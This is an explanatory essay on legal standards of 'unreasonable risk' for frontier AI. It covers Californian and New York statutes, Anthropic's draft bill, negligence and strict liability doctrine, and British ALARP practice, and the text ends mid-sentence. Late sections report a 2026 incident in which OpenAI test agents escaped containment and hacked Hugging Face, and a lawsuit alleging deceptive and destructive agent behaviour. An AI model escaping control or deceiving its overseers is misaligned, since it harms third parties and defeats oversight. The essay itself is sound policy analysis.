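# Turning "unreasonable risk" into a workable test for dangerous AI capabilities

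## What AI laws say about unreasonable risk, and what they leave undecided

"Unreasonable risk" is a legal phrase for a risk that one person may not impose on others. Negligence law, chemical regulation and car safety all rely on this phrase or a similar one, and each field has had decades to work out what it means in practice. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York tried to apply it to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The statutes identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them (more than 10^26 operations). The legislators were worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Their bills prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm, but neither bill included a method for deciding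 whether a given model did.

### SB 1047 and the reasonable person

The phrase "unreasonable risk" came into AI legislation with California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol whose protections met a duty to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". This duty governed the developer's conduct, so a careful developer would have met it even if the model turned out to be dangerous. Section 22603(c), which does not mention care, applied to the model itself. It would have barred release, and any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, "if there is an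 unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Even a careful developer could not have released a model that posed such a risk.

*Critical harm* meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage (adjusted for inflation) from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The term "mass casualties" was not defined.

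The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is nearly circular, but it does rule out a purely personal standard, such as whatever a company's own executives can live with, because courts have long used the reasonable person as a standard in accident cases. The definition doesn't list the facts that matter or indicate how likely a catastrophe must be before a reasonable person would object. The sponsors saw the standard's familiarity as an advantage. Anyone who acts without reasonable care already faces damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and they argued that SB 1047 "provides more clarity than existing tort law".

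They had a point about procedure. The protocol had to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance, which an independent auditor would have done from 2026. But a reasonable-person standard gets its content from judges and juries, who decide case by case, mostly after someone has been harmed. As their decisions accumulate over the years, lawyers can use them to advise clients. No court has yet judged a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, and the ban in section 22603(c) had to be applied before release, when there would be no injury to examine.

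### Ninety-eight days in New York

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act kept the Californian ban almost word for word. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, by Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, quotes the clause, which barred large developers from releasing any frontier model whose deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Gluck classifies this as strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on fault. That fits the wording, since the clause referred to the model's risk and not the developer's care, but it is less clear that it fits the substance. Whether a risk is reasonable may well depend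 on which precautions were available and what they cost, in which case applying the clause would involve most of the same argument as deciding fault.

The New York act was tighter than SB 1047 in other respects. It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. When a human attacker used the model to cause harm, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and someone could reasonably have prevented it. But the act did not define unreasonable risk. It left each developer to design and describe a procedure for testing whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

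Hochul signed the bill with reservations. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized it for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature could have addressed that complaint by defining "unreasonable risk", but it deleted the ban instead. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, 98 days after the original bill. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they also dropped the annual audit and replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", a term copied from California. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 as a transparency and reporting law.

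### Foreseeable, material, imminent

In California, that term comes from SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law does not ban the release of models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its definition of catastrophic risk: a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

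The words "foreseeable" and "material" exclude risks too remote or too slight to deserve attention, but they don't determine whether a risk is worth taking. Death during open-heart surgery is a foreseeable and material risk, yet patients reasonably accept it. SB 53 therefore left companies to decide which risks are acceptable, rather than replacing one test of acceptability with another. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews their adequacy when it decides to deploy. It must follow that framework and may not make materially false statements about it. It may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The idea of balance remains only in the preamble, where the legislature hopes for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable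 risks".

By late 2026, the phrase "unreasonable risk" had dropped out of frontier AI law. Neither California nor New York bans releasing a model because it poses unreasonable risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's frontier law with theirs as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which suggests that Illinois has no such ban either but doesn't rule one out. A bipartisan US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses a different standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk.

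A power to stop a model reappeared in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating on Capitol Hill. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in SB 53, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

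The word "imminent" narrows this condition considerably. A model that gives a group expert help with a pathogen might lead to an attack only after a year of laboratory work. On the day of release that risk is foreseeable and probably material, but a court could fairly hold that it is not imminent. Anthropic's earlier proposal, the Advanced AI Framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026), did not require imminence in any of its options for blocking a model. One option let an agency act where a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even after accounting for active safeguards.

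In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the threshold came directly from Californian law, though it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The figures of 50 people and $1 billion do come from that law, SB 53, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not include imminence. In SB 53, imminence shortens a developer's deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 24 hours. Cimino also likened the blocking power to existing emergency powers for workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison, arguing that one can weigh harm against benefit for those ordinary dangers, but a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards.

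| Text | Risk that triggers it | Size of harm | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "unreasonable" | mass casualties, or $500 million for some harms | no release |
| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | "unreasonable" | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | no deployment |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | "foreseeable and material" | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | published framework, assessments and incident reports |
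| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | foreseeable and imminent | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Commerce may ask a court to block the model |

Read down the middle columns, and the drafters turn out to have put numbers on the harm and adjectives on the likelihood.

### The vocabulary of risk

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. In the biological case it might be a model's ability to talk a novice through growing a pathogen. *Likelihood* is the probability that the harm comes about, which only makes sense over some stated period or number of uses, and *severity* is how bad the harm is if it does. Risk combines the two. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the *expected harm*:

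expected harm = probability × size of the harm

When several outcomes are possible, expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. A 1-in-10 chance of 50 deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths both come to five expected deaths. This method therefore treats the two risks as equally bad, though many people would not.

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the probability or size of a harm, such as filtering dangerous requests, limiting access to vetted users, or keeping the model unreleased. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. The distinction matters for AI because the same model may be dangerous without its filters and fairly safe with them. SB 1047 allowed for this by requiring a testing procedure that takes safeguards into account "as appropriate". Anthropic's framework would have developers report the risk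 that remains after their mitigations.

A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity, for example no more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds because they can test whether a model gives a novice correct instructions, but not how many novices want to kill people or how many would fail at the lab work anyway. SB 53 refers only to capability thresholds and lets each developer choose its own.

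### Two readers, one model

Suppose a developer and its outside evaluators agree on all the facts about a new model (the figures are invented). The model will be on the market for one year. With its present safeguards, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it enables a biological attack, which would kill 20,000 people, so the expected harm is two deaths. The developer could halve the probability by waiting three months to finish a better filter, but it would lose $200 million in revenue.

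Two people could apply the bare phrase "unreasonable risk" to the same release and reach opposite conclusions. The first notes that the product would be used by hundreds of millions of people and cause two expected deaths a year, which makes it safer than many things in an ordinary kitchen. Delaying release would cost $200 million for each expected death prevented. This reader thinks no reasonable person would spend that much, so the risk is reasonable and the developer may release. The second notes that the company would be gambling with the lives of 20,000 people who never agreed to it, when waiting three months would halve the risk. This reader concludes that release is illegal because no reasonable person would refuse to wait.

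Both have applied the sponsors' definition faithfully. They don't dispute the facts, so more evidence wouldn't help them. They disagree about choices that the phrase leaves to the reader.

### What a workable test must fix

There are six such choices.

The first choice is *the quantity measured*. The first reader counted expected deaths, while the second looked at the chance of a massacre. A test has to specify which of these it measures, over what period, for one model or all of a company's models, and before or after safeguards. Because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each by one model would fall outside its definition, although the losses total $2 billion.

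The *baseline* is the situation against which one measures the model's contribution. The sponsors of SB 1047 meant to cover only *marginal risk*, what a model adds to existing dangers, and expected judges to ask whether the malicious actor "could have just caused the harm anyway". The bill therefore excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. SB 53 has a similar exclusion, but the information must be public in a source other than a *foundation model*, a class that also includes smaller general-purpose models. If a model below SB 1047's size limits already provided the information, SB 1047 would have let a large developer cite that model as an existing source, but SB 53 does not.

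Another element is *the line*, the value at which a risk stops being acceptable. None of the texts sets one for likelihood. One court might find a 1-in-10,000 chance of a listed catastrophe "material" while another finds it negligible. Under SB 53, two companies can set different lines for the same ability and both comply.

The two readers disagreed most openly about *the role of cost and benefit*. SB 1047 left it to the reasonable person standard to settle whether a developer may argue that a safeguard was too expensive, and whether a model's benefits can outweigh its danger. Anthropic's draft partly answers the second question, but one-sidedly. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode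 objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

*The burden of proof* matters mainly because people will disagree about the probabilities, which the invented case treated as agreed. If honest estimates of a catastrophe range from one in a million to one in a thousand, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose, wherever the line is set. SB 1047 divided the burden. The developer had to assess its model and have a senior officer sign a statement of compliance, but a court would have stopped a release only if the state's Attorney General sued and won. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found, and the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. Cimino defended this by arguing that a power to halt a model needs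 safeguards against abuse, but conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

The last question is *who decides, and when*. Under SB 53, the developer decides before release. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge decides after an evaluator has found an imminent risk and reported it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The judge would be in the District of Columbia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A late decision can still help if the model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It helps much less if the model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work) are free to download. The sponsors of SB 1047 acknowledged this when they limited the bill's shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controls.

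## How courts weigh precautions against risk

American courts judge unreasonable risks mostly in *negligence* cases, in which someone's failure to take reasonable care injures someone else. In a 1947 case about a sunken barge, the federal judge Learned Hand wrote a formula for deciding negligence cases.

### The barge and the missing bargee

The case was the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges moored outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted away. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her bargee, the attendant who should have been on board, had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

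The tug's side was at fault for the lines. The harder question was whether the barge's owner, the Conners company, had also been careless, because it would then have to bear part of its own loss. Hand went through the earlier cases on absent bargees and found no general rule. He explained that there couldn't be one, since the owner's duty depended on three things that vary with place and time: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

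B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbor and, on the burden side, that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Wartime traffic and short January days made hasty work on the lines likely, and this bargee had made up a story to explain his absence. The court held only that Conners should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours, and it left open whether one was needed at night.

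Conners therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking. It could still recover all of its damages from the collision, because the tug's men would have ignored a bargee who complained about the lines.

### One precaution at a time

A bargee on board would not have changed the chance of the barge breaking away, but he could have limited the damage by calling for help. The right comparison is therefore between his wages and the part of the expected harm (P × L) that his presence would have prevented, which may be much less than the whole. This is why economists apply the test at the margin, comparing the extra cost of a precaution with the extra expected harm it prevents.

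Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1-in-100 chance, over a year, of enabling a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. The developer can add three safeguards, one after another (all figures are invented).

| Safeguard added | Cost | Chance of attack afterwards | Expected harm afterwards | Expected harm prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for dangerous requests | $1 million | 0.4% | $4 million | $6 million |
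| Identity checks on users | $2 million | 0.1% | $1 million | $3 million |
| Human review of suspicious sessions | $2.5 million | 0.05% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The developer has a duty to adopt the filter and the identity checks but not the human review, which would cost $2.5 million and prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm. Comparing totals would make all three seem required, because together they cost $5.5 million and prevent $9.5 million of expected harm. The same mistake can favor the developer, which could bundle the filter with a useless $12 million measure, argue that the package costs more than the entire expected harm, and skip both.

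The precautions a party owes also depend on those others have already taken. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, imagine an expected loss of $100 that the injurer could eliminate for $60, or the victim could halve for $40. If neither acts, both are negligent. But if the victim has already spent the $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, and the injurer no longer owes a $60 precaution. The total cost to society is then $90 ($40 of care and $50 of expected loss), compared with $60 if only the injurer had acted. Feldman and Kim think Hand applied the test by taking the other side's conduct as given, and they show that this can lead to inefficient results. Similarly, a bank that hardens its network against automated attacks may reduce the precautions owed by the developer of the AI model used to attack it.

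### Foreseeable to whom?

The modern American version of the test is set out in section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*. The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose work courts often follow. Under section 3, a person who does not exercise "reasonable care under all the circumstances" is negligent. The "primary factors" in deciding this are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk.

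Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, reads this as Hand's formula stated without algebra, with the word "foreseeable" added. A jury has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would have seemed to a reasonable person beforehand. This protects a developer from liability for a danger that nobody could have anticipated, but not for one it missed because it chose not to look, since the defendant need not actually have foreseen the risk. The Restatement's commentary adds that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. For a frontier model, that would presumably mean testing for dangerous capabilities.

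A separate rule limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Zipursky repeats the standard example of a father who gives his child a loaded gun, which she drops on somebody's foot. Giving her the gun was careless because it might be fired, so the father is not liable for the injured foot. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped its biological tests would not be liable for that reason alone if someone used the model to commit bank fraud.

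### Radios on tugboats

A company accused of carelessness often replies that it did what everyone in the trade does. Hand (1932) addressed this defense in *The T. J. Hooper*, fifteen years before the Anna C. case. Two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Other tows on the same route had heard the forecast and taken shelter. The two tugs had missed it because their radios, which belonged to the crew, were not working. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

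Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints the case's famous passage. Hand conceded that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". He held the tugs liable. Custom is thus evidence of reasonable care, but a company can follow it and still be negligent.

The facts of *The T.J. Hooper* made it an easier case than Hand's famous sentence suggests. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and anyone could buy one. The tug owners had no settled custom to rely on, since some tugs had sets and some did not, and Hand could side with the line that had thought radios necessary. In *Carroll Towing* he was even prepared to let custom decide whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night. A developer that omits a cheap filter its rivals already use is in the same position as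 the tug owners. If no developer has the filter, Hand's sentence still allows a court to find them all negligent, but the court would need to know more about AI safety than the industry has put into practice.

### Do courts really calculate?

Courts mostly don't weigh precautions against risk. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, Wright (2003) counted only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned a test of this kind during five decades as a federal judge. On Wright's reading, Hand never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Wright also counted 57 citations of *Carroll Towing* by federal appeals courts up to July 2002, 25 of them from the Seventh Circuit, the court of Richard Posner, who had championed the formula as a law professor. Standard jury instructions almost never include the formula.

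According to Wright, Posner replies that Hand meant only to "make explicit what had long been the implicit meaning of negligence". On this view, it hardly matters that juries don't use algebra, provided they weigh the same things. The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *Mesman v. Crane Pro Services* (2008) is a fair example. Steel sheets had fallen from a crane onto a factory worker. The court cited Hand's formula and discussed the risk in words. It noted that the crane had little clearance, cold weather made the sheets slippery, one or two loads had already fallen that day, and a falling load would probably kill or badly injure someone. It weighed this risk against the cost of averting the accident.

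This seems right as a description of what judges think about, and the Restatement supports it. But it loses the guarantee that two people with the same facts will reach the same verdict, which would have been the most useful feature for a phrase like "unreasonable risk". Juries that weigh the factors in words can disagree, just as two readers of SB 1047 could.

Wright's other objection is about fairness, and Posner's reply doesn't address it. The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. Wright argues that most people think it wrong to expose others, for one's own benefit, to a substantial risk they have not accepted, even if the benefit is larger than the expected loss. Companies that appear to have done this must often pay punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer on top of compensating the victim. Wright also points to British negligence cases, in which scholars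 have found a test of disproportionate cost rather than literal balancing. This objection matters a great deal for AI because the victims of an engineered pathogen might never have used the model or owned shares in its developer.

It is also unclear whose costs belong in *B*. Perry (2024) gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of risk. Under the traditional test, the driver is negligent for not slowing down. But if the passengers are medical staff whose late arrival costs patients $480, slowing down costs $530 in total, more than the risk it avoids. Perry objects that the traditional test leaves out the patients' costs. Applied to AI, the test would count a developer's lost revenue from a three-month delay but not its users' losses. Wright defines *B* more broadly, to include the benefits a person forgoes by not acting at all, so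 even the formula's critics disagree about what belongs in *B*.

### Whether to do it at all

The developer in the earlier example had three possible safeguards and has installed the two that reasonable care requires, which leaves $1 million of expected harm. If an attack happens anyway, the developer pays nothing because it has taken reasonable care, and the victims bear the loss. If the model will earn the developer $600,000 after all its costs and nobody else gains from it, releasing it makes society $400,000 worse off on average. A developer that takes reasonable care would still release it.

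The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that negligence law gives people a reason to take care while they do something, but little reason to consider whether to do it, or how often. For example, courts examine how a driver drove, but almost never whether the trip was worth making. *Strict liability* supplies the missing reason by making whoever causes harm pay for it, however careful they were. Under this rule, the developer would still install only two safeguards, because the third costs more than it saves. But it would now expect to pay $1 million in damages to earn $600,000, so it would not release the model. SB 1047's ban on release addressed the same decision more directly.

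American courts impose strict liability only in special cases. The relevant one here is the *abnormally dangerous* (or ultrahazardous) activity. Under the Restatement's test, as Weil (2024) quotes it in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Blasting with dynamite qualifies. Even a competent crew that does everything properly can send debris through someone's roof, and it is liable for the damage.

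Weil, a law professor, argues that strict liability suits frontier AI because hardly anyone trains such models and nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Under a negligence rule, victims would also have to prove that the developer should have used a better method, which they may be unable to do if nobody had yet invented one. Strict liability moves that problem to the developers, who understand their systems best. Weil answers the objection that this would stifle innovation by arguing that a model that creates more value than harm should be profitable to build even if the developer pays for the harm.

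That answer assumes the developer can collect most of the model's value. If the model in the example also brought other people $700,000 of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, releasing it would be worth $1.3 million to society against $1 million of expected harm. But the developer would still gain only $600,000, so it would hold the model back. How serious this problem is depends on how much of a model's benefit its developer can charge for, which is an empirical question.

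The doctrine also fits AI imperfectly. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, also favors strict liability, partly because judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research, but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm. Stolen data and lost money may not count. Porcaro would let victims recover from both the companies that host models and those that use them. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the activity not be in common usage, because using a frontier model is common even though training one is rare.

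In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This incident, Porcaro's "perfect example," may illustrate ordinary negligence better than the need for strict liability. Porcaro says OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, but the case for strict liability rests on the danger that remains when safeguards are good.

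### California v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could break into computer networks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task, and that during testing it deliberately removed safeguards it used in its public products. The state also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

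The state still has to prove these allegations, but they closely match the Restatement's factors. The models' known behavior and the earlier escapes bear on the likelihood of harm. The safeguards in OpenAI's public products bear on the burden of taking precautions because, like the radios, they already existed. OpenAI could fairly respond that it cannot measure what a model can do while a filter blocks its attempts. Weak containment and poor monitoring would then be more telling than the missing filters.

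The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and a public nuisance statute (section 3494 of the Civil Code), but not negligence. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state can ask for this without having lost money. But its nuisance claim still raises the question of reasonableness, because California courts treat only a substantial and *unreasonable* interference with the public's rights as a public nuisance.

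OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *The T. J. Hooper* would weaken that as a defense, because a problem shared by the whole industry may mean that the whole industry is behind on precautions. In its announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office also objects to making the public bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. In Feldman and Kim's terms, the state wants the injurer to spend the $60 rather than leave the victim to spend the $40.

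### Where liability runs out

A claim for damages requires an injury. California's suit partly avoids this requirement by using a small incident to seek an order against larger ones. According to Porcaro, the data known to be stolen were fairly harmless, mainly answers to a test of hacking ability. But a state can do this only if somebody notices a small incident. OpenAI, by its own account in the complaint, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. An engineered pathogen could go unnoticed until it caused an epidemic.

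Custom is also weaker evidence when only a handful of companies set it. Hand could compare the two tugs with many others on the same coast. A court that wants to know what careful frontier developers do can look at only a few rivals, all under similar commercial pressure. If they all skip an expensive safeguard, there may be no equivalent of the one tug line that bought radios. Weil also points out that a developer may adopt every recognized best practice and still not have a safe model.

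The most serious limit is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected harm is $200 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year. A $50 million safeguard that halves the probability would prevent $100 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it, even under strict liability.

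Weil proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would provide more money for victims and give insurers a reason to refuse cover to reckless developers. But no insurer could cover the largest catastrophes, so Weil would also have courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer had run. In the example, $190 million of expected harm a year goes unpaid. If a revealing near miss happens about once in fifty years, the developer would have to pay $9.5 billion each time to make up the difference, which is nearly everything it owns. If near misses happen once in five years, $950 million would be enough. Either way, the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen.

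## The British test of gross disproportion

British safety law also compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it reduces, but an employer may have to take a precaution even if it costs more than it saves. The employer may leave it out only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule comes from a mining case that the English Court of Appeal decided two years after *Carroll Towing*.

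### A rock fall at Marine Colliery

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) arose from the death of Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales. He was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay and looked sound, but it hid a "glassy slant", a slippery surface (here a fossilised tree) that does not bind with the surrounding rock. Nobody had propped or lined that stretch of road.

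The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that there had been no sign of a defect, and that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which it could not afford. The court rejected that comparison because only the roads that needed support had to have it, and the Board had never worked out which ones did. The Board's argument was a version of the bundling trick from the negligence cases, since the price of propping all the country's mines made any single prop look unaffordable.

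Lord Justice Asquith described the comparison the Board should have made. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes the passage. The owner weighs "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident. The court also held that cost counts for less as the risk grows, in a passage that appears in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide from UKOPA, the association of British pipeline operators.

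A precaution that costs $5 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm is not required under Hand's formula, but it might be under Asquith's. Under the British test, the owner must also prove the disproportion, whereas in an American negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness.

### Three bands of risk

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" to employers generally. Safety engineers call the resulting standard *ALARP*, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase doesn't settle whether some risks are too high to run at all, or low enough to leave alone. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first addressed both questions for nuclear power. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) traces HSE's framework to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, whose 1987 report recommended that HSE publish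 guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The framework sorts risks into three bands by the chance that a given person dies in a given year.

| Band | Annual risk of death to one person | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
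| Tolerable if ALARP | between the upper and lower limits | adopt every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | the legal duty remains, but inspectors do not usually press for more |

The top band exists because a comparison of costs and benefits can justify treating a few people very badly. Suppose a factory exposes ten neighbors to a 1-in-100 risk of death each year, and could remove the risk only by spending £5 million a year. The expected harm is a tenth of a death a year, so at £2 million per death prevented, removing the risk is worth £200,000 a year. Even ten times that is less than half the cost, so the factory could carry on under this calculation. HSE's upper limit would prevent that, because it rests on the idea that everyone is entitled to a minimum of protection however much others gain. This partly answers Wright's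 complaint that Hand's formula ignores who bears the loss.

In practice, HSE treats its figures as guidelines and allows an activity above the limit to continue for exceptional reasons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites, uses nine numerical targets based on the framework, and only two of the upper limits are legal maximums. According to Fingleton, a plant that exceeds one of the others may keep running if no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and there is a clear plan to reduce the risk soon.

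A bigger difficulty for AI is that the bands measure the risk to one person. The invented model from the start had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 20,000 people. If the victims could be anyone among eight billion people, each person's risk is 1 in 4 billion, thousands of times below the "broadly acceptable" line. The risk would reach that line only if all the victims were certain to come from a single city of two million. HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but it has been less insistent about this "societal" risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. HSE looked to companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

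### Good practice before arithmetic

Most British safety decisions involve no calculation. An inspector first checks whether the company follows *relevant good practice*, the standards that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law for that kind of risk. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, unions, suppliers and other government departments. In an ordinary machine shop, good practice includes guards on the machines, so nobody has to weigh the cost of the guards against the value of preventing an injury.

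A company may use a different method if it can show that the method works at least as well. But HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analyses does not allow a company to use one to justify falling below an established standard.

HSE also warns its staff against enforcing a standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. Some firms do more than they need to and may later return to ordinary good practice. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the court found tug owners negligent partly because another towing line had radios. An HSE inspector couldn't have relied on that line's example alone, although a cheap and fairly reliable radio would probably have been reasonably practicable anyway.

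When good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit, the company must follow whatever does apply, look for further ways to reduce the risk, and adopt them unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. Common sense is often enough to judge this, as in HSE's two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate. For cases in between, particularly new technologies with serious consequences, HSE may want figures.

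### The disproportion factor

The calculation uses a *disproportion factor*, the number by which a safeguard's cost must exceed its benefit before the company may omit it. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views held by the pipeline association, gives the rule. A company may omit a safeguard only if

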